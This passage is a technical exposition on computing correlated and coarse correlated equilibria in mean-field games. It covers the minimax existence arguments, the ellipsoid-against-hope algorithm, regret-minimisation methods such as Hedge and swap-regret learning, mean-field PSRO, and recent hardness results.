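"Reward for the few", where only the less popular of two actions earns a reward, illustrates the difference. If a share 1/2 − δ of the population plays a, the gains from opting out to play a and b are 1/2 + δ and −1/2 + δ, respectively. At the even split they are −1/2 and 1/2. If a device draws each of these populations half the time, both average gains are δ/2. These shrink to 0 as δ does, but at δ = 0 the two populations coincide and the rewards jump, so the set C comes arbitrarily close to (0, 0) without reaching it.

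The argument fails for Nash equilibria at the averaging step. A Nash equilibrium requires a single point g(ν) with no positive coordinates, and the points g(ν) usually don't form a convex set. In "Reward for the few", every g(ν) has a coordinate of at least 1/2.

### Replacing one policy with another

For correlated equilibria, the adversary puts weights λ_ik on pairs of policies. Each pair stands for playing π_k whenever the recommendation is π_i. Writing J_k for J(π_k, μ(ν)), the score against a fixed ν is

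Σ_{i≠k} λ_ik ν_i (J_k − J_i) = Σ_k J_k ( Σ_i ν_i λ_ik − ν_k Σ_i λ_ki ).

The right-hand side groups the terms by the return they multiply. The first term in the brackets is the share of players the replacements move to π_k, and the second is the share they move away from it. If the two are equal for every k, the score is zero whatever the returns are.

A distribution with this property always exists. We can obtain one from a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between the n policies. It jumps from π_i to π_k with probability λ_ik and otherwise stays at π_i. Every Markov chain with finitely many states has a stationary distribution, one that a step of the process leaves unchanged. We take this distribution as ν.

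For example, suppose the adversary puts a weight of 1/2 on replacing A with B, 1/4 on replacing B with C and 1/4 on replacing C with A. The stationary distribution is 20 per cent A, 40 per cent B and 40 per cent C. The score is then

0.1 (J_B − J_A) + 0.1 (J_C − J_B) + 0.1 (J_A − J_C) = 0.

The same separation argument, now with n(n − 1) coordinates, gives a device for every ε > 0 whose pairwise gains G(π_i, π_k) are all at most ε. This is an ε-MFCE in the 2021 sense. To limit the total gain of every swap map to ε, as in the 2022 definition, we bound each pairwise gain by ε/n instead.

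Since Π is finite, we can also use Π itself as the list. This shows that approximate correlated equilibria exist in every mean-field game with finite returns. Muller and colleagues reached the same conclusion through learning algorithms that converge to such equilibria.

In Hart and Schmeidler's proof for N players, the adversary's weights define a separate Markov chain for each player, and the reply draws each player's action independently from the stationary distribution of that player's chain. In a mean-field game all players share one chain, and because there are infinitely many of them, the independent draws become fixed shares ν. The reply to the adversary moves the whole population, so it avoids the obstacle that Muller and colleagues saw, that no finite group of players has any effect. Without continuity, however, the result is no longer exact.

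### From existence to an algorithm

Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden (2008) turned Hart and Schmeidler's argument into an algorithm for games with many players, which they called "ellipsoid against hope". The algorithm needs the number of actions per player to be polynomial in the size of the game's description, and an efficient way to compute expected rewards when players randomise independently (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*). For a restricted mean-field game, this means a short list of policies and an efficient way to evaluate J(π_i, μ(ν)) at any given ν.

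The algorithm searches for the adversary's weights instead of the device. There are only n weights in the coarse case and n(n − 1) in the correlated case, however many population distributions there are. It proceeds as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that contains all weights λ that might still score more than ε against every population distribution collected so far.
2. Take the λ at its centre and compute the reply ν, which is λ itself in the coarse case and a stationary distribution in the correlated case.
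3. Evaluate the n returns at ν. Since λ scores zero there, ν rules out λ and everything on one side of it. Add ν to the collection and shrink the ellipsoid.
4. When the ellipsoid is small enough, solve a linear programme for the best probabilities on the collected distributions.

If the centre isn't a valid set of weights, the algorithm cuts it off without evaluating anything. The "hope" in the name is the adversary's hope of finding weights that always score, which we know in advance don't exist. If returns lie between 0 and 1, any λ that scored more than 2ε against the whole collection would have neighbours that score more than ε, and these would fill a minimum volume. The ellipsoid shrinks below that volume after a number of steps polynomial in n and log(1/ε). No such λ can remain at that point, so by linear programming duality some mixture of the collected distributions is a 2ε-equilibrium.

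With two policies, the coarse version is bisection. In one such game, policy A returns 1 − x² when a share x plays it, and B always returns 1/4. A has the higher return at x = 0.5 and x = 0.75, so the search moves up each time. At x = 0.875, B has the higher return. The best device on these three populations draws 0.875 with probability 12/13 and 0.75 with probability 1/13. A player who opts out of it gains about 0.0018, compared with about 0.0137 at 0.875, the best single population of the three.

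Bisection would also find the Nash equilibrium of this game, at x ≈ 0.866. The collected populations converge to a single point when there are two policies, but they can remain far apart when there are three or more. Their mixture is then a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, but it needn't be close to any Nash equilibrium.

Each step takes little computation in a game with a finite horizon. We follow the players of each policy forward through time, which gives the flow and all n returns in one pass. For ten policies, ten states and five time steps, this takes roughly 5,000 multiplications. If we have to estimate the returns by simulation and each is off by at most δ, the final tolerance grows by at most 2δ. In a stationary game whose transitions depend on the population, by contrast, evaluating J could be intractable, because we may not be able to find the population's long-run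 distribution.

The algorithm also avoids the test for complete positivity that makes some searches over pair probabilities hard. It builds the device from actual population distributions, so we never have to check whether a device exists for a given matrix. But it doesn't let us choose which equilibrium we get.

### Policies that nobody can list

The length of the list matters because there is a condition for each pair of policies. A game with |A| actions, |X| states and T decision times has |A|^(|X|T) deterministic policies. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 times, this is 2^50, or about 10^15. That gives about 10^30 pairs, compared with 90 for a list of ten policies. The algorithm above runs in time polynomial in the number of policies, but this is still impractical when there are so many.

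The larger search space is less of a problem for coarse correlated equilibria. If transitions don't depend on the population, the adversary's weights matter only through the probability that a player who opts out is in each state and takes each action at each time, which is 100 numbers in the example. We can reply by letting the whole population behave according to these probabilities, and the score is again zero. No similar shortcut works for swap maps in general, because a player can respond differently to each of the 2^50 possible recommendations. If transitions do depend on the population, the 100 numbers are not enough even in the coarse case, because the same policy leads to different states under different flows.

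In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that a large set of policies can make correlated equilibria as hard to find as Nash equilibria. They study polytope games, in which each player chooses a point in a polytope, a flat-faced shape defined by linear inequalities. A short list of inequalities can give a player a vast number of strategies. For example, 100 inequalities describe a 50-dimensional cube, which has 2^50 corners. Computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete.

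Their proof starts from fixed points, which are as hard to compute as Nash equilibria. Given a continuous function f that maps a cube to itself, they construct a game in which the first player chooses a point x to match the second player's point y, and the second chooses y to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, the points recommended to the first player are only guaranteed to form what Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set, a finite set S in which every point is a weighted average of the values of f on S.

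A fixed set needn't contain a fixed point. If f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, then {0, 1} is a fixed set, but the only fixed point is 1/2. To rule out such sets, Anagnostides and colleagues replace f(x) with (1 − α)x + αf(x), which has the same fixed points but moves each point only a fraction α of the way toward f(x). For α = 0.1, the example becomes 0.8x + 0.1, which brings every point closer to 1/2, so its only fixed set is {1/2}. In general one value of α is not enough, so the proof uses several copies of the function side by side, each with a different α. Any sufficiently accurate fixed set of the combined function then contains an approximate fixed point of f in at least one copy. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument with several values of α, and the researchers then simplified it.

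The result applies only when the algorithm lists the atoms of the equilibrium and their number is at most some fixed power of N, the length of the game's description. The tolerance must also be small relative to the number of atoms, because a loose approximation to a fixed set is easy to find by applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point and keeping all the points. For polytope games with a constant number of players and rewards that are linear in each player's own choice, the unconditional theorem requires a tolerance exponentially small in N.

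Under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, a tolerance of 1/N^c is enough, for some constant c. According to this conjecture, satisfying most of the gates in a certain kind of circuit is as hard as satisfying all of them. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has announced a proof.

The same group had published a weaker result in May 2026, in the first version of a paper now titled *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. It showed that correlated equilibria of certain games are at least as hard to find as the fixed point of a contraction, a function that brings all points closer together. That problem is in PPAD but may be easier than the hardest problems in that class. A revision in November added the PPAD result. The revision also shows that, for learning in extensive-form games, which have a tree of moves, as in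 poker, making swap regret very small can take exponentially many rounds. The complexity of computing a correlated equilibrium of such a game by other means remains open.

### What carries over to mean-field games

Neither hardness result applies to a restricted game with a short list of policies, since the algorithm above solves it in polynomial time. The results also don't settle the question for mean-field games with all their policies, because the games in the May paper have rewards that are quadratic in a player's own choice, whereas the return in a mean-field game is always linear in a player's own mix of policies.

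The October theorem covers rewards of this linear kind. It builds the missing quadratic term into the polytopes, using extra variables and inequalities to give each player a penalty very close to the square of their chosen point. The policies of a mean-field player also form a polytope if transitions don't depend on the population, but its constraints only require that probability be conserved from one period to the next, and there is no obvious way to encode the extra inequalities in them. A proof for mean-field games would also have to assign the different roles in the construction to players who are all alike, but it can use their starting states to do this, as Yardim and colleagues do.

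Correlated equilibria aren't always hard to find when there are too many policies to list. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), by the same group, considers games in which a few players observe a common state that changes over time. As in an MFCE, the mediator shows each player a complete policy at the start. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the paper gives an efficient way to find correlated equilibria if the horizon is finite and the number of players is fixed.

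However, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute in Markov games where a single player controls the transitions. These two papers study finitely many players with a shared state. A mean-field player sees only their own state, so neither paper answers the question for mean-field games.

### Two meanings of "restricted"

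Some games restrict which combinations of strategies players may use together, rather than limiting each player to a short list of policies. The players may share a budget or a limited resource, for instance. Economists call these generalized games. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that finding a correlated equilibrium in them is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Their two-player sketch shows how a constraint can undo the benefit of correlation. When the players choose actions i and j, the second player earns B_ij and the first earns −B_ij. A rule requires the first player to use each action as often overall as the second player does. Let h be these common frequencies and b the second player's average reward under the device.

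The first player's only permitted way of opting out is to draw an action independently from h, which earns −h^T B h. The second player may opt out in favour of any mix y, which earns h^T B y. Nobody gains by opting out if

−b ≥ −h^T B h and b ≥ h^T B y for every y.

Adding the two inequalities eliminates b, the only term that depends on how the device correlates the players, and leaves

h^T B h ≥ h^T B y for every y.

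This means that h is a best response to itself, so it is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of another two-player game. If B is a block matrix like the one above, finding h is PPAD-hard. The full proof also handles constraints that hold only approximately. It shows hardness for two players at a tolerance that shrinks polynomially, and for many players who each have only a constant number of actions and constraints.

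A restricted mean-field game with a list Π_n has no rule of this kind, because players may switch to any listed policy whatever the others do. The minimax argument depends on this freedom, which gives the adversary the same set of weights λ to choose from against every device. If a rule barred players from driving into the city centre more often than the average player does, the permitted deviations would depend on the device, and we could no longer swap the order in which λ and the device are chosen.

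## How are these equilibria computed in practice, and how well does it work?

The ellipsoid algorithm can easily find approximate correlated equilibria in theory, but ellipsoid methods tend to be slow on real problems. Muller and colleagues (2021) use a simpler approach. A learning algorithm picks a sequence of population distributions, and that sequence is the correlation device, so there is no need to search the infinite-dimensional space of devices.

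### A learner's history as a correlation device

At each step t = 1, …, T, the learner picks a population distribution ν_t in Δ(Π_n), and the whole population plays it. The learner then sees the returns J(π_i, μ(ν_t)) of the listed policies, and its reward is their average, weighted by the shares ν_t(i). Once the flow μ(ν_t) is fixed, this average is linear in the shares. This is therefore online linear optimisation, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a point and learns only afterwards which linear function determines the reward.

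External regret is what the learner missed by not playing one fixed policy throughout. At step t, policy π_i would have earned g_i(ν_t) more than the learner did, so the average external regret is

max_i (1/T) Σ_t g_i(ν_t).

The empirical play, as Muller and colleagues (2022) call it, is the device that draws one of ν_1, …, ν_T with equal probability. A player who opts out of it and plays π_i instead gains the average of g_i(ν_t) over all steps, which is the same quantity. The average external regret is therefore at most ε if and only if the empirical play is an ε-MFCCE of the restricted game.

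The same argument works for correlated equilibria. Swap regret is what the learner missed by not applying the best swap map u to everything it played. On average over the steps, this is

max_u (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i ν_t(i) [ J(u(π_i), μ(ν_t)) − J(π_i, μ(ν_t)) ].

For each u, the average is the expected gain from deviating from the empirical play according to u. So if the average swap regret is at most ε, the empirical play is an ε-MFCE in the 2022 sense. Internal regret counts only the replacement of one policy with one other, and a learner that keeps it low gives an ε-MFCE in the 2021 sense.

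Regret compares the learner's performance with that of a fixed policy against the flows that actually occurred. This comparison exactly matches the situation of a single deviating player in a mean-field game, because one player can't change the flow. In most other games it would be odd, because the other players might have reacted to a different choice.

Some algorithms guarantee low regret against any sequence of bounded rewards, even if an adversary picks each reward after seeing the learner's choice ν_t. This guarantee covers the mean-field game, where the reward at step t depends on ν_t. The method therefore works without monotonicity, and even without continuity.

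### How long Hedge takes

Hedge is one of the simplest algorithms with such a guarantee. It gives each policy a share proportional to exp(ηS_i), where S_i is the total return of π_i so far and η is a step size. All shares start equal, and the shares of successful policies grow.

To bound its regret, suppose that all returns lie between 0 and 1, and let W be the sum of the weights exp(ηS_i), which starts at n. At step t, W grows by the factor Σ_i ν_t(i) exp(ηJ(π_i, μ(ν_t))). By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of this factor is at most η times the learner's return plus η²/8. If R is the learner's total return after T steps, then

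ln W ≤ ln n + ηR + Tη²/8.

But W is at least as large as the weight of the best single policy, so ln W ≥ η max_i S_i. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by ηT gives

average external regret ≤ ln n/(ηT) + η/8.

The best step size is η = √(8 ln n/T), for which the bound is √(ln n/(2T)). With ten policies and a target of ε = 0.01, Hedge needs

T = ln 10/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 11,500 steps

with a step size of 0.04. For a hundred policies the number only doubles, to about 23,000, because it grows with the logarithm of n.

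The learner doesn't have to converge. In "Reward for the few", where only the less popular of two actions earns 1, Hedge starts at the even split, and b earns 1 because ties go to b. With η = 0.04, Hedge then moves to 49 per cent a and 51 per cent b. Now a earns 1, so Hedge returns to the even split, and it alternates between these two populations for ever. In both, some player could gain at least 1/2 by switching. But a player who obeys the empirical play earns 0.495 on average, and one who opts out earns 0.5, a gain of 0.005, which equals the η/8 term in the bound.

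### Controlling swap regret, and what it costs

Low external regret doesn't imply low swap regret. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to get low swap regret from algorithms like Hedge. For each policy π_i, the learner runs a separate copy of Hedge, which proposes a distribution q_i to play in place of π_i. The learner then plays the ν that these proposals leave unchanged:

Σ_i ν(i) q_i = ν.

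This ν is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, as is the reply to the adversary in Hart and Schmeidler's argument. Copy i receives every return multiplied by ν(i).

Because the proposals leave ν unchanged, the copies' rewards add up to the learner's return. Each copy does nearly as well as any fixed replacement for its policy, falling short by at most its external regret. A swap map chooses one replacement for each policy, so the learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

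The number of steps needed depends on how much information the learner receives at each step. Muller and colleagues give the orders of magnitude below. The figures in brackets are for ten policies and ε = 0.01, and omit constant factors.

| Target | Only the played policy's return is visible | All n returns are visible |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCE, through external regret | n log n/ε² (230,000) | log n/ε² (23,000) |
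| MFCE, through swap regret | n³ log n/ε² (23 million) | n log n/ε² (230,000) |

If we know the rules of the game, we can compute all n returns in one pass forward through time, so the right-hand column applies. With only a simulator, getting all n returns usually takes n separate simulations. Computing an MFCCE then takes n log n/ε² simulations in total, whether the learner sees all n returns at each step or only one. Computing an MFCE takes n² log n/ε² simulations if the learner sees all n returns at each step, which is n times fewer than if it sees only one.

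If the returns are noisy and the learner averages M simulations for each, it needs M times as many simulations. Muller and colleagues estimate that adding a policy to a payoff table takes about n/(αε²) simulations, where α is the acceptable probability of an error larger than ε. By their estimates, an MFCCE takes about log n times as many simulations as the table, and an MFCE about n² log n times as many when only the played policy's return is visible. But in most mean-field games the table doesn't contain enough information, and it still has to be solved after it is filled in.

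### Mean-field PSRO

Regret minimisation finds an equilibrium among the listed policies. To reach an equilibrium of the full game, Muller and colleagues use regret minimisation as the inner solver in a mean-field version of PSRO, which starts with a short list of policies and extends it in rounds. All players share one list. In each round, the inner solver runs until it finds an ε-equilibrium ρ of the restricted game, and the algorithm then adds best responses to ρ from the full game.

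The best response depends on the type of equilibrium. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the deviator hasn't heard a recommendation, so there is a single best response, the policy π that maximises

Σ_ν ρ(ν) J(π, μ(ν)).

For a correlated equilibrium, the deviator has heard some π_k and has updated their beliefs, so there is a separate best response for every policy that the device recommends:

the policy π that maximises Σ_ν ρ(ν | π_k) J(π, μ(ν)).

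A device that recommends ten policies can add up to ten new ones in one round. The 2021 paper assumes that transitions don't depend on the population, so each search for a new policy is an ordinary single-player decision problem with averaged rewards.

Like ordinary PSRO, the algorithm must eventually stop, though it may have to add every policy in Π to its list first. When it stops, the best deviation in Π is already on the list and gains at most ε, so ρ is also an ε-equilibrium of the full game. Whenever Muller and colleagues' program finds no new policy, it halves the tolerance and continues, typically down to 10⁻¹².

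The choice between the two kinds of best response can affect what the algorithm returns. For example, in the game where items A and B have damaged versions C and D, each worth 0.05 less, the algorithm might start with the list {C, D}. The inner solver may then return the coin toss between "everyone wears C" and "everyone wears D". Opting out is worse than obeying, but A and B are tied as the best ways to opt out, so the algorithm adds one of them, say A. The coin toss is still a coarse correlated equilibrium of the longer list. If the solver returns it again and the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of A again, the algorithm stops with a device that recommends only damaged items.

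The correlated version computes a separate best response to each recommendation, C and D, and so adds both A and B. An exact correlated equilibrium over the enlarged set can't recommend C or D. For the coarse version, Muller and colleagues also suggest dropping the initial policies after the first round. Only those policies can be strictly dominated, because every policy added later is a best response, and a best response is never strictly dominated.

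Regret minimisation is not enough to find Nash equilibria, because the empirical play may be far from any single equilibrium population. Muller and colleagues instead minimise the largest deviation gain directly over Δ(Π_n) with CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method. It samples candidate points from a distribution, keeps the better ones, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them. The guarantee for Nash equilibria assumes that this search succeeds, which isn't certain because the objective usually isn't convex.

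### Bandit compression

The empirical play weights every step equally, including the early ones, when Hedge still often picks bad policies. Suppose one policy always earns 1 and another always earns 0. With η = 0.04, the share of the bad policy after t steps of Hedge is 1/(1 + e^(0.04t)). That share averages about 0.035 over the first 500 steps, which is also the gain from opting out of the empirical play. By the last step it has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a device that always draws the last population is almost exactly an equilibrium.

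Muller and colleagues therefore choose new weights for the draws, a step they call bandit compression. They solve the linear programme for the best device with a fixed list of atoms, using the T populations in the learner's history as the list. The resulting weights are the best possible for these draws, so they can't do worse than the empirical play, which weights the draws equally. With ten policies, the coarse programme needs at most ten atoms from a history of 11,500 populations. Having fewer atoms makes the next best-response computation easier, because it has to take every remaining draw into account.

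In a test on the first round of PSRO in a crowd-movement game, compression gave a much smaller gap than equal weights after the same number of steps. Muller and colleagues have no theorem showing how much compression speeds up learning in general.

Errors in the estimated returns limit the benefit. If every return is off by at most δ, each deviation gain is off by at most 2δ, because it is the difference between a return and an average of returns. These errors can make the programme's chosen weights look up to 2δ better than they are and the best weights look up to 2δ worse, so the chosen device is at most 4δ worse than the best one.

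Random errors partly cancel out if the device has many atoms. For 50 policies and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, Muller and colleagues estimate that the loss is almost certainly below 0.07 if the weights are spread evenly over 50 draws, and below 0.5 if all the weight is on one draw. Compression tends to produce few atoms, so the errors cancel less. It also favours draws that look good because of a lucky error, and the estimate ignores this effect. Simulating the few selected draws again would reveal such errors and would take little computation.

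### The 2021 experiments

Muller and colleagues tested mean-field PSRO on four games. Two are small, with three actions and no time dimension. In biased rock-paper-scissors, wins and losses have different sizes:

r(A, μ) = 0.5 μ(B) − 0.3 μ(C), r(B, μ) = 0.3 μ(C) − 0.7 μ(A), r(C, μ) = 0.7 μ(A) − 0.5 μ(B).

In Coop/Betray/Punish, players can cooperate, exploit cooperators, or punish exploiters at some cost to the cooperators. The rewards are quadratic in the population shares. The larger games, Crowd Modelling and Predator-Prey, have many states and come from earlier work on Nash equilibria.

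The inner solver for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria was regret matching, which plays each policy in proportion to its accumulated regret and gives no weight to policies whose regret is negative. In both small games, PSRO reached all three kinds of equilibrium to within numerical precision after a few rounds. In the larger games, the gaps for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria fell to about 0.1, so a player could still gain about that much by opting out or by disobeying one of the recommendations.

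The comparison with other algorithms covers only Nash equilibria, because Muller and colleagues knew of no other method for computing correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. Online mirror descent did about as well as PSRO in Coop/Betray/Punish but didn't converge in biased rock-paper-scissors, and fictitious play found no good equilibrium in either game. In the larger games, PSRO did worse than both. It reduced the gain from deviating but took much longer, which Muller and colleagues attribute to slow evaluation of the returns and the many steps needed to compute each restricted equilibrium.

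These results show that the method works in small games without monotonicity, where Nash algorithms can fail. They are weaker evidence about large games, because PSRO computed every best response exactly. In games with too many states to enumerate, it would need reinforcement learning to compute best responses, and the experiments didn't test that.

### Learning to predict the returns

Wang and Wellman developed a similar algorithm for Nash equilibria at the same time and concentrated on reducing the number of simulations. Their inner solver is either fictitious play or replicator dynamics, in which a policy's share grows in proportion to its deviation gain:

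new ν_i = ν_i + η ν_i g_i(ν).

Since the algorithm almost never meets the same ν twice, it can't reuse the returns it has already simulated.

Wang and Wellman therefore train a neural network to predict the returns. The network needs only the policy's number on the list and the n shares in ν as input, because ν determines the flow for a fixed starting distribution. The full flow would be an unwieldy input, since it gives the share of players in every state at every time.

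When PSRO adds a policy, the network has not yet been trained on it. The solver starts near the previous equilibrium, where the new policy has a small share. While that share stays small, the algorithm simulates only the new policy and uses the network to predict the returns of the old ones, with the nearest mixture of old policies in place of ν. Once ν is too far from any such mixture, the algorithm simulates all the policies and trains the network further on the results. It also stops the inner solver early, since an exact restricted equilibrium is often not the best target for the next policy.

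The main tests used a variant of the beach game played on a ring, with a bar at one point and a small penalty for moving. Nine versions combined 10, 50 or 100 positions with 10, 20 or 30 time steps, and three more used a two-dimensional beach. The network and early stopping together reduced the number of simulations to about a sixth, with almost the same accuracy.

In all twelve versions, Wang and Wellman's algorithm also had lower regret than fictitious play applied directly to the full game, and its lead grew with the size of the game. This is compatible with Muller and colleagues' finding that PSRO was slower than fictitious play, because Muller and colleagues measured running time, while Wang and Wellman count rounds. Each round of Wang and Wellman's algorithm contains a whole run of the inner solver, so PSRO can make more progress per round and still take longer.

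### Mirror descent without a list

Muller and colleagues (2022) study two algorithms that use the full set of policies from the start. Both were developed to find Nash equilibria in monotonic games. In games that aren't monotonic, the populations they produce may never converge, but the history of those populations can still be a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Online mirror descent keeps a score for every action in every state. At each step, it adds the reward a player would expect from taking that action in that state and then following the current policy. The new policy plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

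In a game with a single decision and continuous learning time s, the share of policy π_i changes according to

d/ds ln ν_i(s) = g_i(ν(s)).

Integrating this equation from 0 to τ gives a total regret of ln ν_i(τ) − ln ν_i(0) for not having played π_i. A share is never larger than 1, so ln ν_i(τ) is at most zero. If the n shares start equal, −ln ν_i(0) is ln n, so the total regret is at most ln n and the average regret is at most (ln n)/τ.

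With several decision times, the same calculation applies in each state. If transitions don't depend on the population, we can weight the results by the probability that the deviator reaches each state. The total regret is then at most the number of decision times multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. For five decision times and two actions, this bound is 5 ln 2, or about 3.5. If there are also ten states, as in the earlier example, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, but mirror descent needs only 100 scores.

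Mirror descent doesn't converge in biased rock-paper-scissors, where the only Nash equilibrium has about 21 per cent of players in A, 30 per cent in B and 49 per cent in C. In continuous time, it circles this point on a closed loop. Every ln ν_i returns to its starting value after one loop, so every policy has a total regret of exactly zero over the loop. A device that draws a random moment of the loop is therefore an exact MFCCE, although the population never gets any closer to the Nash equilibrium.

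On a computer, mirror descent has to take discrete steps. In a game with a single decision, it then becomes Hedge, whose bound on average regret has an extra term of η/8. With a well-chosen step size η, the average regret falls like 1/√T, rather than like 1/τ as in the continuous version.

### Two ways to average the past

In fictitious play, everyone repeatedly plays a best response to the average of past behaviour. Ordinary fictitious play averages the past flows and responds to the result. Muller and colleagues' variant, joint fictitious play, chooses the policy with the highest average return against the past flows. The two methods can choose different policies when returns are non-linear.

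Ordinary and joint fictitious play can choose different policies. Suppose policy A returns x², where x is the share of the population using A, and policy B returns 1/4. If the population has spent half its time at x = 0.8 and half at x = 0, the average share is 0.4. A returns 0.16 at that share, so ordinary fictitious play chooses B. But A has returned 0.32 on average, so joint fictitious play chooses A. External regret depends on these average returns, which ordinary fictitious play doesn't track. Muller and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary fictitious play minimises this regret in mean-field games.

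The stated result for joint fictitious play is that average regret falls like 1/t in continuous time. This is true if the whole population always plays the latest best response and mixes tied policies so that they stay tied. The leading policy's total return then grows exactly as fast as the population's, so total regret stops growing.

With discrete steps, this version can fail badly. In the Hipster game, where players want to avoid the crowd, everybody wears A, then everybody wears B, and so on. They always earn −1, while a player who wore A throughout would earn −1/2 on average.

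In Muller and colleagues' algorithm, the population plays the average of all past best responses, which avoids this problem. However, their proof bounds the regret of a player who uses the latest best response, not the regret of the population, which need not vanish. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if everybody starts with rock, the continuous-time version of this averaging goes through ever longer cycles, and the gain from opting out never falls below about 0.24. Hedge is safer because its guarantee covers discrete steps and applies to the population's own play.

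### The 2022 experiments

Muller and colleagues ran mirror descent, joint fictitious play and mean-field PSRO on three games with three actions each. In the Dominated-Action game, where C is a slightly worse version of A, all three algorithms eliminated C. Mirror descent and joint fictitious play converged to everyone playing A or everyone playing B, depending on where they started.

In a variant of this game, C is worse than A only while somebody plays B. Joint fictitious play dropped C at once, because A was always at least as good. Mirror descent reduces the share of an inferior action only gradually. When it started with less than half the population playing B, B disappeared while some of the population still played C. A and C were then equally good, so the population stayed at a mixture of the two.

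In biased rock-paper-scissors, mirror descent and joint fictitious play both cycled. PSRO's coarse correlated equilibrium consisted of three populations that each played almost a single action. Players who hear such a recommendation can tell what everyone else is doing, so they would often want to disobey it. The correlated equilibrium that PSRO found recommended populations much closer to the Nash equilibrium. Regret matching was faster than polynomial weights, a relative of Hedge. These examples use very small games and do not measure how the algorithms scale.

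### Work since then

Guo and Laurière include mean-field PSRO in their survey of November 2026 and recommend its approach for building a small library of strategically distinct policies. They also describe Bench-MFG, Magnino and colleagues' 2026 benchmark for stationary games. It includes a new method for computing Nash equilibria, particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best points found so far. Like CMA-ES, it treats the gain from deviating as a black box. The benchmark compares this method with fictitious play, mirror descent and other standard algorithms on several classes of games.

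A black box isn't necessary if rewards are linear in the population and transitions don't depend on it. Guo and Laurière note that the search for a Nash equilibrium then splits into finitely many linear programmes. In a restricted game of this kind, we can guess which policies are in use, then require that they all earn the same and that no other policy earns more. Ten policies allow 1,023 guesses, and each additional policy roughly doubles that number.

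In June 2026, Campi and colleagues published a no-regret algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria in continuous time. Its average external regret after N steps is of order 1/√N, without a monotonicity condition. They assume that the population doesn't affect how players move and that a player who opts out has exactly one best strategy against each correlation device. Their main aim is to choose among equilibria, but the algorithm can also be used to search for an equilibrium when it doesn't matter which one.

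Unlike Hedge, it adjusts the whole device at every step, so each step is a search over an infinite-dimensional space. To run it on a computer, Campi and colleagues represent the device with a neural network. The moderator draws a random signal, and the network turns the signal, the time and a player's state into a randomised recommendation. A differential equation then gives the population flow if everyone complies. Training adjusts only finitely many parameters, but the problem is no longer convex, and the search covers only devices that the network can represent.
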